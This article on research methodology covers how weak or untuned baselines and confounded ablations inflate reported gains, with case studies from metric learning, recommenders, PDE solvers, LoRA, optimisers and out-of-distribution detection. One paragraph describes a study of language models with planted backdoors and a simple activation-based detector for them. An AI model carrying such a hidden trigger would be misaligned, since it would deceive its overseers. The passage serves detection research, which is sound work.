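# Weak baselines and unattributed gains in AI safety method papers

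## What a baseline shows and how a gain is attributed

In machine learning, a baseline is the simpler or existing method with which researchers compare a new one. Papers on AI safety methods depend on such comparisons. A paper might propose a way to detect a language model's false answers, or to stop users from talking the model into helping with a crime, and report that the new method scores higher than some alternative. The significance of that result depends heavily on the alternative. A weak baseline is one that the researchers left out, tuned badly, or gave less data, compute or information than the new method, and it can make an improvement appear where there is none. A separate problem is the unattributed gain, a measured improvement whose cause nobody has separated from other changes made at the same time. The gain may be real, but the method in the paper's title may have had little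 to do with it.

### Floors, controls and matched comparisons

Suppose a detector of deceptive answers is right 95% of the time. If 95% of the answers in the test are honest, a program that calls every answer honest is right just as often. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, call a program of this sort a trivial predictor: it returns a constant or applies a fixed rule, with no fitted parameters. They use it as the zero point of a scale for how much of a new method's gain a simple baseline recovers:

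$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{M_{\text{simple}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

Here $M$ is the score on the task's metric. If the trivial predictor scores 50, the simple baseline 86 and the new method 90, the simple baseline recovers 36 points of the new method's 40-point gain over the trivial predictor, or 90%. Readers can't calculate this share if a paper reports only the new method's score.

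The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* by Bista (2026) describes a baseline as an experimental control, and different baselines control for different things. Beating random guesses rules out luck as the explanation for a result. Beating the trivial predictor also rules out a lopsided test set, and beating a plain request to the model also rules out that the model would have done the task if asked. Bista adds that the baseline has to match the claim. A method that trains agents under safety constraints is expected to produce fewer violations than an algorithm with no constraints, so the informative comparisons are with other constrained methods and simple rule-based controllers.

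Nearly every method has settings that training does not determine, such as the learning rate, the layer of the network to work on or the wording of a prompt. Choosing them is called tuning. Researchers normally train on one part of their data, tune on another (the validation set) and report results on a third (the test set). The test set is held-out data, meaning data used in neither training nor tuning. Krishnamachari (2026) points out in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* that if researchers tune every setting on the same data that produces the headline number, the number measures tuning and not generalisation. The same problem can arise more slowly when a researcher keeps revising a method after looking at its test scores, which, according to Bista, turns the test set into a validation set.

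A matched comparison changes only the method and keeps the model, data, compute, available information, tuning effort and scoring equal. Settings can still differ between methods, because a learning rate that suits one may make another perform badly. Bista's standard is that each method should get a comparable opportunity to perform well.

### Methods and measures

A language model turns text into numbers and transforms them layer by layer, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. At each layer, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. In the transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to this vector, so the output stays available to later layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internals.

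Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest form adds a fixed direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to an activation $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$. Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset. These methods can often be used for the same purpose. To make a model more polite, a developer could ask it to be polite, fine-tune it on polite conversations, or add a "politeness" direction to its activations. Asking takes by far the least work, which is why a prompt so often belongs among the baselines.

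A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input or output from activations:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

The probe learns $W$ and $b$ from labelled examples, and $g$ converts the weighted sum into a prediction, such as the probability that the answer is false. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder computes the features and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

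$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative numbers with zero. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where the first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The vector $z$ is longer than $h$, commonly 2 to 16 times as long in the work that Barez and colleagues survey, but most of its entries are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then matches something a person can recognise.

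The usual metric for detectors is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare the positives are, which is convenient but can mislead when they are very rare. For example, a detector that catches 95% of bad inputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones has a high AUROC, but if one input in 1,000 is bad, it raises about fifty false alarms for each bad input it catches.

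Free-form text is harder to score, so many papers use a judge, which is a language model or classifier that grades another model's outputs. In work on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtained an answer that the judge labelled harmful.

Probes show how much the meaning of a score depends on the baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then did the same on 100 copies of the network with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer were their scores statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks, although the gap widened in later layers. Presumably the words of a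 review already carry much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to detect.

Under the same control, BERT's middle layers still outperformed the random networks when the probes predicted parts of speech, and another model's final layers clearly outperformed them in a test of geographic knowledge. An easier control to run, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang (2019), keeps the network and assigns random labels to the inputs. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, and a low value suggests that the probe is just good at fitting patterns.

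### How a comparison misleads

The most direct way to make a new method look good is to leave simple methods out of the comparison. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) lists insufficient comparison among the weaknesses of research on models' internals, and notes that prompting and fine-tuning often beat that field's own methods at steering. The omission may not be deliberate, since a team that works on activations may not think to compare its method with a prompt. The problem also occurs outside AI safety. Ellington and colleagues cite a comparison in biology by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, in which none of seven deep learning models outperformed simple baselines at predicting how cells respond to perturbations.

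A paper can also include a competing method as a baseline but not tune it. If researchers spend weeks tuning their own method and run the baseline on default settings, part of the gap comes from the difference in tuning. Several published gains in machine learning shrank once someone tuned the baseline. Bista recommends that papers state the tuning budget, for example 30 validation runs for every algorithm.

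A baseline may also have fewer resources than the method it is compared with. A paper may compare a probe trained on 5,000 labelled examples with a prompt that uses none, an attack that tries 500 variants with one that tries once, or a detector that has access to activations with one that sees only text. Such comparisons can be worth making, because a developer who has the labels should use them. But the result supports a claim about the method together with its resources. To judge the method itself, a reader needs a comparison in which the baseline has the same resources.

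The metric or the judge may favour the new method. Suppose a steering technique makes a model mention honesty in every sentence. A judge that checks only whether the topic comes up will give full marks to text that no reader would want. The risk grows if researchers developed the method against the same judge that grades the final test. It also grows if they pick the metric after the experiment. Krishnamachari advises fixing one primary metric beforehand and reporting the others whether or not they favour the method.

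Some tests are too easy to show which method is better. Barez and colleagues recount a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of models with a planted backdoor, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. MacDiarmid and colleagues took the average activations for "yes" and for "no" as answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the averages as a detector. Its AUROC exceeded 0.99. They suggest that triggered and ordinary inputs lie so far apart in these models that many directions separate them. If so, the near-perfect score is weak evidence for this direction in particular, and a rival method that also reached 0.99 would not necessarily match it on a harder case.

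Finally, authors may change several things at once. Here every number in the paper can be correct and the conclusion still wrong.

### Splitting a gain between its causes

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, called this pattern a failure to identify the sources of empirical gains. The standard remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see how much of the result depended on it. Krishnamachari describes three designs: removing components from the full system one at a time, adding them to the baseline one at a time, or replacing a component with a simpler one.

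In a hypothetical case, a team trains a model to refuse harmful requests using a new loss (the quantity that training minimises) and a new dataset. The team reports a score of 70, compared with 60 for the old loss and dataset. Someone then tests the two missing combinations, which are the new loss with the old dataset and the old loss with the new dataset.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
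| Old loss | 60 | 68 |
| New loss | 62 | 70 |

The headline gain is 10 points. The new loss adds 2 of them, both without the new data (60 to 62) and with it (68 to 70). The new data adds the other 8, so if the paper is about the loss, four fifths of its gain came from the data.

The split is this clean only because the two changes do not interact. Suppose that both together had scored 76. The new loss is then worth 2 points on the old data and 8 on the new, and "how much did the loss contribute?" no longer has a single answer. Taking components out of the full system credits the loss with 8 points and the data with 14, which adds up to 22 although the whole gain is 16. Adding them one at a time gives the loss 2 points if it goes in before the data and 8 if it goes in after. The size of the interaction is the score with both changes, minus the score with each alone, plus the score with neither,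 a formula that *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, applies to its own components:

$$\Delta = M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{loss}} - M_{\text{data}} + M_{\text{neither}} = 76 - 62 - 68 + 60 = 6$$

In the original table, the same sum is zero. One could split the 6 points evenly, bringing the loss's share to 5 and the data's to 11, but that split is a convention rather than a finding. Printing all four cells is better.

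Whether two changes interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If the baseline's error rate is 40% and each change halves it, the error rate is 20% with either change and 10% with both, so there is no interaction in ratios of error rates. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% with either change and to 90% with both. The interaction in accuracy is −10 percentage points, because each change alone adds 20 points but the two together add only 30.

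Noise also makes gains hard to attribute. If each cell has a standard error of 1 point and the cells are independent, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a single comparison cannot distinguish a 2-point effect from no effect. The interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is 2 points. Krishnamachari suggests ten runs per configuration as a practical minimum. The number of configurations also grows quickly with the number of components. Four components make 16 combinations, and *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) ran a selected eight of them rather than changing one component at a time, which would have missed any pair that helps only in combination.

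*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) provides a real table of this kind. It compares two algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) refined trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and earned higher rewards. But PPO's standard code also contained nine details that TRPO lacked and the PPO paper barely described, such as rescaled rewards and a shrinking learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tested each algorithm with and without such details on simulated walking and hopping robots, and averaged each result over at least 80 trained agents.

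| Task | TRPO, no details | PPO, no details | TRPO with details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2043 | 2142 | 2466 | 2513 |
| Walker2d | 2791 | 2735 | 3050 | 3292 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1030 | 806 |

On Hopper, PPO with its implementation details scores 470 points more than TRPO without them, and adding the details to TRPO raises its score by 423. On Humanoid, PPO's core algorithm scores 88 points more than TRPO's without the details but 224 fewer with them. On Walker2d the pattern reverses, with PPO's algorithm slightly behind without the details, by less than the margin of error, and 242 points ahead with them. An ablation on a single task would have suggested a different conclusion about the algorithm depending on the task.

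Some of the 224 points in the Humanoid reversal may come from tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best set of details for TRPO and gave it an extra training schedule, while PPO used a standard configuration. However, *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) also found TRPO ahead of PPO when both had the details. It found TRPO ahead without them too, which does not fit the Hopper and Humanoid results above.

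The gain from a technique can depend on the size of the model as well as its other components. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements in language-model training save far more compute at large scale than at small scale, so the measured rate of progress depends on the reference baseline. Such a technique can therefore show only a modest gain in a matched comparison at small scale but a large gain in one at large scale.

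## Machine-learning gains that shrank when baselines were tuned

If two methods are equally good, the one tuned for longer will on average score higher. Suppose a method's scores across its possible settings are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and researchers try settings at random and keep the best. On average, the best of 10 trials scores $1.54s$ above the mean, and the best of 50 scores $2.25s$ above it. If $s$ is 2 points, a team that gives its own method 50 trials and the baseline 10 should expect a gain of about 1.4 points even if the methods are equally good. If the baseline gets only one trial, the expected gain is 4.5 points.

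Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give a formula that does not assume a normal distribution. It uses the $N$ random trials that researchers have already run. Let $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ be the share of those trials that scored at most $v$. The expected best score from a budget of $n$ trials, where $n$ is at most $N$, is then

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v \left( \hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n \right)$$

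The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of $n$ draws is exactly $v$, which happens when all the draws score at most $v but not all of them score below it. If three trials scored 60, 70 and 80, then with a budget of two trials the probabilities that the best score is 60, 70 or 80 are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the expected best is 74.4. With a budget of one, it is 70. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that this estimator is biased and tends to be too low, and they derived an unbiased one. The bias arises because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging over pairs of different trials gives 76.7 in the example.

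Which model performs better can depend on how many tuning trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a small neural network on a task that sorts sentences into five levels of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 trials, and the network did with more. Readers usually can't tell which side of such a crossover a paper's comparison is on. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials.

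### When a tuning advantage carries over

A setting can come out on top because it is good or because it was lucky, for example with a favourable random seed or validation set. If the true quality of the settings has variance $\sigma_q^2$, luck adds variance $\sigma_e^2$, and both are normal, the share of the winner's lead over the average setting that should remain on new data is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

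If the two variances are equal, the 4.5-point lead above should fall to about 2.25 points on a fresh test set. If the settings are all equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the lead should disappear.

A held-out test set removes the part of a tuning advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from better settings. A better learning rate still helps on new data of the same kind. Crediting the method for that gain is a mistake, because the baseline might have gained just as much from the same search.

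### Weak baselines that later papers copied

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can find other photographs of the same species of bird, for example. Two classic training losses, the contrastive loss and the triplet loss, date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss requires each image to be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by some margin. Later papers often reported more than twice the accuracy of the contrastive loss and nearly 50% more than that of the triplet loss.

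Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, traced some of the low baseline scores to what appears to be a single 2016 paper. Its code used only a small fraction of the pairs and triplets available in each batch, and it set the triplet margin to 1, although the best value tends to be around 0.1. Most later papers cited the low numbers instead of running the baselines. Some also used a stronger network than competing methods did. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a dataset of birds, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet, which the competing methods used. Most papers also had no validation set and tuned on the test set.

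In their re-run, Musgrave and colleagues used the same network and image processing for every loss. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of automated search with cross-validation, then 10 training runs with the best settings. In cross-validation, each part of the training data serves once as the validation set. The table shows the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

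| Dataset | Contrastive (2006) | Triplet (2006) | Best newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 64.2 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 79.1 | 85.5 |
| Products | 73.1 | 72.7 | 76.2 |

Musgrave and colleagues call the improvement over the years "marginal at best". That seems slightly harsh for the cars and products datasets, where gains of 3 to 4 points remained and the 95% confidence intervals are only a few tenths of a point wide, although taking the best of twelve newer methods slightly inflates those gains. No gain remained on the birds dataset. The best losses on cars and products, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

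Research papers on recommender systems also often compared new neural networks only with older ones that had never been tested against a well-tuned simple method. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods from leading conferences and could reproduce seven. They compared these seven with simple heuristics, such as recommending items that attracted the same users as the items a person already chose, and gave each heuristic 35 rounds of tuning. The heuristics often outperformed six of the seven. On data from Pinterest, one of the six put the right item in its top five 68.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the item-similarity heuristic. On data from the review site Epinions, the same neural method did so 42.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for showing everyone the most popular items.

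The re-run also corrected errors unrelated to baseline tuning. The code for two methods used test results to choose the number of training passes. A third method, SpectralCF, beat the best heuristic by 50% on the film-rating data its authors had shared, but item popularity in that test set was very different from what a random split would produce. On fresh random splits, SpectralCF's top 20 recommendations included 18.4% of the relevant items, slightly less than the most-popular list and far less than the best heuristic, which reached 29.1%. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues asked SpectralCF's authors about the split and received no explanation.

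The comparison may have favored the heuristics, because they got a new hyperparameter search while the neural methods mostly kept their reported settings. Those settings should have been close to the best, since the data and code were the same, but the re-run did not test this.

The seventh method, a neural model called Mult-VAE, beat every heuristic by 10% to 20%. Its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, was much smaller. On Netflix data, Mult-VAE placed 26.3% of the relevant items in its top 20 recommendations, compared with 25.5% for SLIM. The two were about equal on a measure that gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list, and SLIM was slightly ahead for short lists.

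*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a larger study by the same group, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (2025) re-examined models that try to infer a user's current intent. It again found untuned baselines, as well as baselines held back by a limit on the size of their internal representations.

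### Choosing settings for unfamiliar data

Tuning is harder when the test data differ in kind from the training data. In domain generalisation, researchers train a classifier on, for example, photographs and paintings and test it on cartoons. Specialised algorithms look for patterns that hold across all the training domains. The baseline is ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error. Papers in the field used different networks and different rules for choosing settings, and some didn't state a rule at all, so readers could not rule out that settings had been tuned on the test domain.

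*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised algorithms on seven datasets. All of them used the same networks and data, and each got a random search of 20 trials per test domain. The researchers repeated the whole study three times, including the search, so that one lucky search could not decide the result, and trained 45,900 networks in total. When they chose settings on held-out data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and the specialised algorithms ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

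Invariant risk minimisation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had helped invent, scored 66.0%. It beat ordinary training on one artificial dataset of coloured digits, where the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain, but only when the tuning used data from the test domain. It then scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen on the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. The algorithm may well do what its designers intended, but the study found no legitimate way to choose the settings that make it work.

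Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. This part of the comparison was not matched, because the re-run often used a larger network and stronger image augmentation (random crops and colour changes) than earlier papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that the result does not refute the earlier work, since some of the competing methods might also improve with these techniques.

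### Solvers that were slower than they needed to be

Partial differential equations describe physical processes such as the flow of air over a wing. Standard programs solve them approximately, often on a grid, and a finer grid makes the answer more accurate but slower to compute. A neural solver is trained on such solutions to produce new ones faster.

Grid resolution is also a setting, and many papers left it too high for the standard solver. They compared a fast but less accurate neural solver with the very accurate program that had produced its training data. A standard solver on a coarse grid would also be far faster than the same solver on a fine one. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal runtime. They also require an efficient standard method for the equation,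 because some methods are orders of magnitude faster than others. Choosing such a method takes expertise that many machine-learning teams lack, although researchers have begun using AI agents to build strong baselines.

McGreivy and Hakim found 76 articles on fluid-related equations that claimed to beat a standard method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) broke at least one of the two rules. The 14 articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains. When McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten results against stronger baselines, the standard solver did better in seven. The other three gains shrank. Two speedups fell from about 1,000 times to 7 times, and a method that had needed 4 to 8 times fewer variables than its baseline now needed 2 to 4 times fewer.

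McGreivy and Hakim mainly picked highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so the seven losses in ten are not an estimate for the whole field. But such speed comparisons usually leave out the computation needed to train the network and generate its data, which favours the neural solvers. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a re-run of one neural solver that counted the computation used in training. Even if only the network's prediction step counted, it would take about 16 million solutions to make up for the training. With everything counted, the solver never caught up. On every non-trivial problem, its errors were also 2 to 40 times larger than the original study had reported, though on two types of problem they were still below those of the published baselines.

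Brandstetter (2024), the first author of one of the seven methods that lost, responded in *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*. Brandstetter acknowledged that fair comparisons with earlier methods are difficult, but still called machine-learning solvers promising and asked for stronger benchmark problems. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026), a review of the field, uses McGreivy and Hakim's count as its main example of exaggerated claims. It adds that a neural model trained for one equation and one geometry has an unfair advantage over a software library built to handle many.

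### Training language models

Similar re-runs have since reached methods for training language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to fine-tune a model. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product adds a correction:

$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ its output and $\gamma$ a scaling factor. Many papers propose improved variants of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) checked 64 of these papers and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. At their best settings, all ten methods scored within 1% to 2% of each other. Some variants scored slightly higher than plain LoRA when $A$ and $B$ were larger and slightly lower when they were smaller.

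The best learning rates differed by as much as a factor of ten, so using the same rate for every method could determine which method scored highest. In *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on school mathematics problems at a very low learning rate, against 52.8% for plain LoRA. But plain LoRA's best score across eight learning rates was higher than that of most variants. LoRA-GA's initial gradients (the signals that determine each update) are about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, which helps when the learning rate is too low but matters much less at higher rates.

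Papers on new optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights during training, claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers had used a poorly tuned AdamW baseline. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, matching the largest claimed gain. The learning rate is only one of the nine items that *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists for tuning in a strong AdamW baseline.

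After Wen and colleagues tuned the optimiser AdamW and ten alternatives, none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Those that use whole matrices to transform the updates, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast on models below 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute this largely to that study's smaller batches of training data and, for the larger models, to less tuning of the learning rate. Even careful comparisons can therefore disagree when they use batch sizes suited to different hardware.

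Optimisers continued to improve against a strong baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) used the same AdamW baseline and again found a gain of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon that keeps the overall size of the weight matrices fixed during training gained 20% to 30%, and its advantage grew with longer training.

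## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: the maximum softmax probability

An image classifier trained on cats and dogs has to label even a picture of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog". Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ in kind from the training data, so that the system can pass them to a person or give no answer. In most tests, the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes that were absent from training. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treated this as a safety problem because classifiers often give no sign that they are wrong. One of their examples is a medical model that makes a confident diagnosis when it should have flagged the case for a person to review.

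They proposed a very simple method and invited other researchers to beat it. A classifier computes a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each of its $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad s_{\text{MSP}} = \max_k p_k$$

An input counts as unfamiliar if this score is below some threshold. The method needs no extra training or data, and it has no other settings. (Sequence likelihood is a similar score for text that a language model generates.)

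The probability is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was 90%. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached an AUROC of 95% when the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes. The lowest AUROC was 61%, for a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text and tested on blogs. Blogs are fairly similar to newspaper text, and inputs that resemble the training data have remained the hardest to detect.

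### The rival scores

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), makes two changes. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

$$s_{\text{ODIN}} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\tilde{x})/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\tilde{x})/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log \max_k p_k(x; T)\right)$$

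The shift tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

Mahalanobis distance, which Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed for this task in 2018, uses activations instead of logits. It compares the activations $h$ just before the final layer with the average $\mu_c$ for each class in the training data:

$$s_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

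Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training activations. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations along directions where the training data vary little.

The maximum logit leaves out the softmax. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), combines all the logits. With the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar, the two are

$$s_{\text{logit}} = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

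Suppose that a classifier with three classes gives one image the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (8, 7, 0).

| Score | (4, 1, 0) | (8, 7, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 8 |
| Energy score, $T = 1$ | 4.07 | 8.31 |
| Maximum softmax probability at $T = 10$ | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The first image is more familiar according to the maximum softmax probability, but the second is more familiar according to the maximum logit and the energy score. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit of the first image would double its maximum logit and leave its probability at 0.94. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score at $T = 1$. A high temperature, as in ODIN, can also reverse the softmax's order.

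Neither ranking is right in general. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller activations. If so, the overall size of the logits is useful information, and the softmax removes much of it. But the classifier is also more likely to get the second image wrong, because that image's top two classes are nearly tied.

### Tuning on the unfamiliar data

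ODIN's settings need tuning, whereas the maximum softmax probability has nothing to adjust. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) reports that the original procedure tried 21 values of $\varepsilon$ on a validation set of half familiar and half unfamiliar images, and repeated the search for every unfamiliar dataset in the benchmark. ODIN was therefore tuned separately for each kind of unfamiliar image, but in deployment nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. If developers do have examples, a matched comparison would give them to the baseline too, for instance by training a linear probe to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

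This information can improve detection a lot. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied Mahalanobis distance on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reduced the activations to between 32 and 256 directions, computed from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept the number of directions that gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In one of the networks, directions chosen for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

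In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared about 40 methods under a stricter rule, that the unfamiliar images used for tuning share no classes with those used for testing. The table gives AUROC in percent for some of the scores. "Near" images, such as objects from other classes, are harder to detect. "Far" images include textures and, for CIFAR-10, digits.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
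|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability in every column and on the benchmark's two other collections of familiar images. ODIN did worse on near images for all four collections but better on far images for three. Tuning may not be the only reason for these weak results, because Zhang and colleagues also left out two older test sets, introduced with ODIN, in which visible artefacts made detection trivial.

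No method was best on every test. ASH, which deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, beat the baseline by 10.5 points on far images for ImageNet but was 12.8 points worse on near images for CIFAR-10. It also did much worse on transformers than on the convolutional network in the table. The nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to the closest training images in activation space, did well on CIFAR-10 but was 4.9 points behind the baseline on near images for ImageNet.

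On ImageNet, two newer scores, the maximum logit and the energy score, each beat the baseline by more than 4 points on far images but were within half a point of it on near images. Those small differences mean little, since all the ImageNet figures in the table come from one trained network. ASH gained 2.2 points on near images, and 4.7 when it and the baseline both used a network trained with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies into the training images.

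### Better-trained classifiers

All of these scores also depend on the underlying classifier. Vaze and colleagues studied open-set recognition, a closely related task in which researchers train a classifier on some classes of a dataset and test whether it notices the others. Papers on newer methods reported large gains over baseline figures from a 2018 paper, but the newer methods often used their own learning-rate schedules, networks or image augmentation. Vaze and colleagues retrained the ordinary classifier for longer, with stronger augmentation and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). They then made similar improvements to the training of two newer methods. The AUROC figures, averaged over the six standard test sets, were as follows:

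| Method | Earlier training | Improved training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.0 | 92.8 |
| OSRCI | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| ARPL + CS | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Maximum logit | not reported | 94.6 |

OSRCI trains on generated images that resemble the known classes but belong to none of them. Its published lead of 1.8 points became a deficit of 6.2 points. For each class, ARPL + CS learns a point in activation space that represents everything outside the class, and it also generates confusing examples. Its published lead of 14.0 points fell to 1.7 with improved training, and replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit removed the rest.

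Most of the apparent improvement in detection therefore came from better training. Across the methods and datasets that Vaze and colleagues tested, AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy on the known classes. When a paper doesn't report accuracy, readers can't tell whether a higher AUROC came from a better detection method or from better training.

The re-run may have favoured the baseline somewhat, because Vaze and colleagues developed the training recipe on it. A third method, OpenHybrid, fell well short of its published results when they ran it, probably because its original training was much longer. OpenHybrid's published score of 95.0% on the CIFAR-10 test is still higher than the retrained baseline's 93.6%. On new tests with bird species and aircraft models, the maximum logit beat a version of ARPL by about 4 to 5 points, but on ImageNet it was about 1 point behind.

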